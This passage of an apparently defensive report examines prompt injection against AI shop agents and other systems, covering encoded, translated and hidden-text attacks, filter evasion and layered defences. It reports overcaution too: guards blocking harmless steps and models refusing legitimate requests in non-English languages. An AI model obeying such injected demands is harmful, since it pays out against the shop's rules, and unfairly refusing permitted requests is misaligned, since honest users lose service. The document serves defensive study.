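None of the 13 relied on switching languages. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past a filter with an email in ordinary English. The attacker addressed the email to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the filter didn't recognise it as an instruction to a model.

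In about half of the incidents, the attacker hid ordinary text from people, for example in white type or in a comment that the page doesn't display. PIAtlas doesn't count this as obfuscation. If it did, the share of incidents with obfuscation would be far higher than one in 13.

Thirteen incidents are too few for a reliable estimate. One in 13 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 0.2% to 36% even if the incidents were a random sample, which they are not. Most involve coding assistants, browsers and other systems with powerful tools. Security researchers also wrote most of the attacks to demonstrate a flaw, and a plain instruction is enough for that if it works.

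### OWASP's incident data

OWASP used a much larger collection for its 2026 list of risks. According to Cyber Security News, the project gathered 7,714 reported incidents from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and incidents for 25%. Prompt injection came first, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone.

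The weighting makes such a result possible. Suppose each risk gets a score between 0 and 1 from the voters, *v*, and another from the incidents, *d*, and the total is

score = 0.75*v* + 0.25*d*

A risk with full marks from the voters and no incidents would score 0.75, while one with 0.6 from the voters and full marks for incidents would score 0.70. These numbers are invented and OWASP's method may be more complicated, but first place reflects what practitioners believe more than what the databases contain.

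OWASP says that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the low count understates the risk. It calls this a "defense effect", according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article by the security software company Invicti.

Strong defenses are a plausible explanation for the low count, but this is hard to test because the count would also be low if attacks were rare or did little damage. You could compare companies with strong and weak defenses. If defense is the reason, injection should be common where defenses are weak. Many small shops with ready-made chatbot plugins probably have weak defenses, but they are also unlikely to notice or report an attack.

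For leaks of sensitive information, the second risk on the list, the votes and the incident data agree closely. Companies try hard to prevent leaks too, so defense alone doesn't explain why injection, unlike leaks, rarely appears in the records. Classification could be part of the reason, since a database may list an incident as a leak even if an injected message made the agent reveal customers' addresses.

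The ranking also sorts incidents by type of risk, so it can't show how many injections were encoded or written in a language other than English. A wrongly paid refund would probably not appear in the data, because it is neither a software vulnerability nor a harm that people usually report to a public incident collection.

### How the records can all be right

Each collection covers different people facing different obstacles.

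| Record | Who wrote the attacks | Main obstacle | How common disguise was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in PIAtlas | Mostly researchers | Often none at the time of writing | 5.4% |
| LLMail-Inject | Contestants | Filters and other injection defenses | 69% |
| Cisco Talos' logs | Criminals and possibly some security testers | Mostly the model's own refusals | No sophisticated encoding, no rate given |
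| Incidents in PIAtlas | Mostly security researchers | Varied | One or two of 13 |

Attackers have little reason to disguise a request that works in plain language. Suppose everyone starts with a plain request, the system blocks a fraction *b* of these, and each person it blocks then sends *k* disguised versions. The share of disguised messages in the log is

share = *bk* / (1 + *bk*)

The same people with the same habits can produce very different logs, depending on how many plain requests a system blocks. In a hypothetical case where each person sends one plain request and those who are blocked try two disguised versions, disguised messages make up 9% of the log if the system blocks 5% of plain requests, and 66% if it blocks 95%.

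The Rufus case fits this account, since the researchers used a number code to get past filters that would normally have stopped the plain request. The Talos logs fit it less well, because some of those attackers met refusals and didn't turn to encoding. One switched to a model without safeguards, and another kept insisting that the devices he was attacking were his own virtual machines.

The type of obstacle may explain the difference. Attackers have a reason to disguise their text when a filter looks for suspicious text, and to argue or lie when a model refuses requests without proof of permission. The competition's data could help test this, because contestants faced several levels of defense, but Damianakis and Psounis combined the levels in their comparison.

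If the idea is right, a shop whose agent often accepts false stories should see few encoded refund demands. The number may rise after the shop adds a filter that blocks plain demands, even if no more people are trying to cheat. If each blocked person makes two disguised attempts, blocking 50% of plain demands instead of 5% would raise the disguised share of all attempts from 9% to 50%. The shop can check for this by looking for conversations in which a customer's plain demand fails and the customer then repeats it, encoded or in another language. A customer who writes in Turkish from the start wouldn't count.

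## What defences have been shown to do

A shop can undo some of these disguises before the input filter checks the message. Later defences include the model's training, the system prompt and checks on the agent's replies and actions. Most measurements come from tests using harmful requests or planted instructions, so they apply only partly to attempts to get around a refund rule.

### Cleaning up the characters

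Normalisation rewrites a message in standard characters by deleting invisible characters and replacing look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic "о", with the letters they resemble. Unicode's conversion rules do only part of this, because they treat the Cyrillic and Latin letters as different characters. The program in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) therefore also uses a table of look-alikes.

The clearest measurements come from detectors of AI-written text, which disguised characters can fool in the same way. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), invisible characters made one detector label 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written. Normalisation reduced this to 1.0%. For AI-written texts with look-alike characters, normalisation restored detection to 86–104% of its usual level. When the attack also swapped words, detection recovered to only 16–91%, because normalisation can't restore the original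 wording.

Developers should normalise the messages a filter checks but not the texts it is trained on. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that normalising the training texts removed the disguised examples the detector needed to learn from.

Too much cleaning damages legitimate messages. Graves recommends removing only the character patterns that hide text, because deleting every zero-width character breaks some Indian scripts and emoji. Replacing every Cyrillic letter would turn a Russian message into nonsense. A shop could make those replacements only in the copy the filter checks and let the agent read the original letters. It should remove hidden text from both copies, since the agent might otherwise decode it.

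*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing text before and after cleaning and raising an alert if cleaning removed hidden characters. A shop can also clean the reviews and web pages its agent retrieves, though *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) notes that this may remove useful content. *enclawed* (2026) describes a security framework that includes similar cleaning but does not guarantee that the framework will stop prompt injection.

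### Decoding or rejecting codes

Normalisation does not change Base64 text, because Base64 already uses ordinary letters and digits. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an input scanner for agents that make payments. The scanner caught instructions written with look-alike or invisible characters and instructions in six languages other than English, but it missed instructions written in Base64 or in the encoding used in web addresses.

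The paper proposes decoding encoded text before scanning it but doesn't measure how well this works. One code can also contain another, so a thorough program would decode the message repeatedly until nothing changed and scan every version. The paper didn't test nested codes. Amazon made a similar fix when it updated Rufus's filters to detect number codes, but it didn't publish a retest.

Rejecting encoded text is simpler, and few honest customers would notice. But tracking numbers and long web links can also look encoded, so a shop should first test the rule on past messages. *ClawGuard* (2026), a defense for agents that run computer commands, flags unfamiliar disguises for a person to review.

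Decoding doesn't help if the filter can't decrypt the message. Encrypted instructions got past some AI assistants' filters in August 2026, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

### Translating before filtering

A shop with a good English filter can machine-translate each message and filter the translation. Researchers at Meta tested this approach in *Translate, then Detect* (2025), using texts in 17 languages that people had labeled as toxic or harmless. They scored each filter by this probability:

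AUC = Pr(a toxic text scores higher than a harmless one)

A filter that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

The best combination of translator and English filter beat the best filter for untranslated text in 13 of 16 languages. The filters for untranslated text were trained on a different kind of text from the test, as is usual when a company uses a ready-made filter. In seven languages, the researchers also had a filter trained on the same kind of text as the test, and translation beat that filter in only three.

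Translation helped more in languages with plenty of web text and good translators, so it helps speakers of low-resource languages least. Chat models sometimes refused to translate toxic text. Training a model specifically for translation reduced these refusals but could make detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

These filters screened for insults and hate speech, so they would not catch a polite false story about a delivery date in any language, however good the translation.

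### Filters for many languages

Filters that read the original message vary widely in accuracy. *LionGuard 2* (2025) used 391 test cases that people wrote in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Microsoft's Azure filter classified 81.2% correctly in Chinese, 70.5% in Malay and 66.7% in Tamil. OpenAI's moderation service classified 53.8%, 39.8% and 36.1% correctly, which is worse than random guessing in Malay and Tamil. *SEALGuard* (2025) reports that the OpenAI service caught 59.7% of unsafe prompts in English but only 29.4% in Southeast Asian languages.

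Newer filters do better on standard tests of harmful requests but can still miss violations of specific rules. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from 17 AI regulations and policy documents, then had models write requests that broke or followed those rules, in 13 language settings. Some requests were "official-sounding", hiding the violation in professional or bureaucratic language.

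| Filter | Caught, simple requests | Caught, official-sounding requests | Harmless simple requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 97% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 27% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 4% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The top two filters received the relevant rule along with each request. Zhao and colleagues also built BabelGuard and trained it on data from the same benchmark, which probably helped its scores. OpenAI's service did reasonably well on a separate test of toxic prompts, so its 1% result here is mostly because it is designed to detect a different kind of content. A general safety filter installed by a shop is likely to miss refund demands for the same reason.

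Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026), in *MIPIAD*, built a filter for instructions planted in emails, tables and other documents, in English and Bangla. It combines a small language model's estimate that a text contains an attack, *p*ₜ, with an estimate based on short fragments of text, *p*ₗ:

*p* = *αp*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*p*ₗ

The weight *α* was chosen using separate data. The combined filter caught 89% of attacks and had an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct.

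That score is less impressive than it looks. One of the comparison models flagged every text and still got 0.83, because about 71% of the test texts contained attacks. The published scores also imply that the combined filter flagged about 11% of harmless texts. In real use, where attacks are rarer, this matters much more. If a share *π* of texts contain attacks, and the filter flags a share *r* of attacks and *f* of harmless texts, then

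share of flags that are correct = *πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

If 1 in 100 texts contained an attack, the filter would catch 89 of the 100 attacks in 10,000 texts. It would also wrongly flag about 1,100 harmless texts, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

Muhtadi and Tazwar also tested the filter with seven models. Average attack success fell from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bangla. The fall is modest for a filter that catches 89% of attacks, probably because a flag only added a warning to the system prompt and the model still read the text. Success fell from 61% to 46% in the "emoji substitution" category and from 52% to 31% in "substitution ciphers". These names may describe what the planted text asks the model to write, so these results are weak evidence about disguised input. The Bangla attacks were machine translations of English templates, and real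 ones could be harder to detect.

A filter also has to receive the whole conversation, which Eurostar's did not.

### Safety training in more languages

The model may still refuse a harmful request that gets past the filter. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest safeguard.

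Deng and colleagues, who built the MultiJail test in 2023, also proposed an early remedy called Self-Defense, in which a model generates safety examples in many languages and developers then train it on them. According to *MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), this kind of training made models safer but worse at other tasks, and the safety gains didn't carry over well to new languages or jailbreaks.

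Dunca and colleagues tried another method on LLaMA-2-7B, the model that Shen and colleagues used. While the model processes a harmful request, the method disturbs its activations to make a harmful answer more likely and trains the model to refuse anyway. This is meant to prepare the model for attacks that aren't in the training examples. The researchers trained the model on six languages and kept three others for testing.

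The best version of the defence cut the average success rate of harmful requests across the nine languages from 4.1% to 1.0%. The starting rate was low because the requests included no jailbreak tricks. The rate also fell in the three languages left out of training, from 5.5% to 2.0% in Mandarin, 5.9% to 0.1% in Greek and 5.8% to 0.4% in Vietnamese. The model's scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

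The results for low-resource languages are much weaker evidence. The untrained model's rate was only 0.5% in Swahili and 0.4% in Amharic, but Shen and colleagues found that most of its relevant answers to harmful requests in low-resource languages were harmful. The low rates are more likely due to bad translations and a judge model that was inaccurate in both languages than to good safeguards.

Few companies can use any of these methods on a rented model, and none of the methods would teach it a shop's 30-day limit.

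### Stricter system prompts

A company can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested several such rewrites against documents with planted instructions to save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand.

One part of the study used 200 documents in 20 languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Hindi. The researchers compared a simple warning with a prompt that an optimization program had refined against attacks. They also let an attacking model adapt its text to the defence. The table shows how often the false memory was saved.

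| Model | No defense | Simple warning | Optimized prompt | Optimized prompt, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 94.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 95.5% | 94.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87.5% | 77.0% | 7.5% | 55.5% |

A simple warning was enough to protect Gemini but barely helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. An optimized prompt worked much better, though an adapted attack still succeeded against Kimi more than half the time. The models could still save memories when users directly asked them to.

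The results for documents in other languages were similar to those for English documents. But the attack text stayed in English, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prompts would stop an instruction written in Igbo or Base64.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried marking each document as untrusted and telling the model not to save memories from it. A shop could mark customer reviews this way, but it can't tell the agent to ignore instructions in the chat, because honest customers use the chat to ask for refunds. The self-checking prompt tested in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* has the model check its own answer for hate, instructions for wrongdoing and private or unsafe content. A shop would have to add its refund rule to that prompt.

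### Checking the reply

An output filter can help with encoded demands, because the agent may answer "[refund demand, encoded]" in plain English.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao and colleagues tested the filters on replies as well as requests. No filter caught even half of the replies that broke a rule. BabelGuard-7B caught 49%, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B caught 44%, and several others caught less than 5%. The replies were deliberately borderline, so the filters would probably do better on obvious violations.

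A refund promise is easier to check than most other replies, because a filter can find the promise and compare it with the shop's payment records. The filter still has to recognise the promise in every language the chatbot writes, and it should decode or block any encoded reply.

### Checking the action

A company can also check each tool call before its software carries it out, and some companies use a second model, called a guard, to do this. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards on 1,220 steps taken by agents doing jobs such as banking and travel booking. They translated the user's request but not the agent's actions, so the guard's correct decision stayed the same.

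| Guard | Harmless steps blocked, English | Harmless steps blocked, Amharic | Attacks caught, English | Attacks caught, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 1.2% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| TS-Guard | 7.1% | 8.9% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | 38.8% | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | 15.8% | 54.0% | 46.6% |

Mid-sized guards tended to block more harmless steps when the request wasn't in English, and some small ones missed more attacks. Results for the strongest commercial guards barely changed. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it, which suggests the language itself affected the guards.

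The averages did not show some severe failures. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated one request for a Paris hotel into Turkish, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the agent's steps to blocking 92%. Gemini was stable, but it made the same decisions when the researchers removed the user's request altogether, so it was judging only the agent's record of its work. That worked here, but some actions are acceptable only if the customer asked for them.

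Ordinary code avoids the language problem when the rule depends on facts in the company's records. The lamp shop's refund function could pay only if all three of these conditions hold:

- today − purchase date ≤ 30 days
- account on the order = account logged in
- refund ≤ amount paid − amount already refunded

Every value comes from the shop's own systems, not from the customer's message.

Suppose a logged-in customer sends an encoded message that demands a refund for a lamp bought 45 days ago and claims a manager has approved it. The filter can't decode the message, but the agent does and treats the claim as true.

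| Layer | What happens | Does it stop the payment? | Does it stop a false promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter without decoding | Passes the message to the agent | No | No |
| System prompt | The agent ignores the 30-day rule and calls the refund function | No | No |
| Date check in the refund function | Finds 45 days and returns an error | Yes | No |
| Output check against payment records | Finds a promised refund but no payment, and replaces the reply | The date check already has | Yes |

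Without the date check, the refund function would pay immediately. An output filter might then delete the message "Your refund is on its way", but the money would already have been sent.

The code protects only the actions it checks. If the agent can also issue gift cards or change the purchase date, a customer who can't get a refund may ask for one of those instead. If the function makes an exception whenever the agent enters "arrived damaged", the customer only has to persuade the agent that the lamp was broken. A manager's approval should therefore come from the manager's own login. Legitimate exceptions, such as for a parcel that arrived three weeks late, need confirmation from a person or another reliable record.

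### What honest customers pay

Every filter blocks some honest users, and some filters do so more often in certain languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how a filter can learn to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger. Its developers chose training examples to break that link, and track false alarms and missed attacks separately in each language. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter designed mainly for Russian and trained on disguised harmless texts as well as disguised harmful ones. This should help the filter classify texts by their meaning instead of their odd spelling.

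The model itself can also refuse unfairly. Lucas and colleagues describe a student who asks in Javanese about the Indonesian mass killings of 1965–66 and gets no help, while the same question in English gets a thoughtful answer. For a shop, the equivalent is a customer who follows the return policy but can't get a refund.

Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, report an average delay of 47 milliseconds for a multilingual filter, too short for a customer to notice. Translation and a second large model add more time and expense. According to Lucas and colleagues, non-Latin scripts can already cost up to 5.6 times as much to process because models split them into more tokens.

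When a filter checks a translation of the customer's message, a translation error can cause a false alarm or a missed attack. If the agent also works from the translation, the error can change the customer's request, for example by turning "I don't want to cancel" into a cancellation. Giving the agent the original text avoids this second problem, provided that the agent handles the language well.

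### Offering only tested languages

A company could limit its agent to languages in which it has tested both attacks and honest requests. The experiments on guards support this, because tests in English wouldn't have revealed the failures in Turkish or Amharic. A shop that offers Tamil without testing it may be relying on a filter that is wrong more than half the time, and may give customers incorrect answers that nobody on its staff can read.

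A strict limit on supported languages would exclude many people who have done nothing wrong. Few safety studies cover low-resource languages, so speakers of those languages could wait a long time for service. Lucas and colleagues point out that language often reflects a person's region and class, which makes unequal service a question of fairness. A dishonest customer can also switch to a supported language, where a false story may work just as well.

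The security argument for limiting the agent to tested languages is strongest when the agent itself decides whether to pay a refund. If code enforces the refund rule, a message in an untested language can't trigger a forbidden refund, though customers may still get wrong answers or unfair refusals. The shop could then let the agent answer in that language, tell customers that the service is less reliable and offer to connect them to a person. Decisions that code can't check, such as whether to believe that a lamp arrived broken, should go to a person until the shop has tested the agent in that language.
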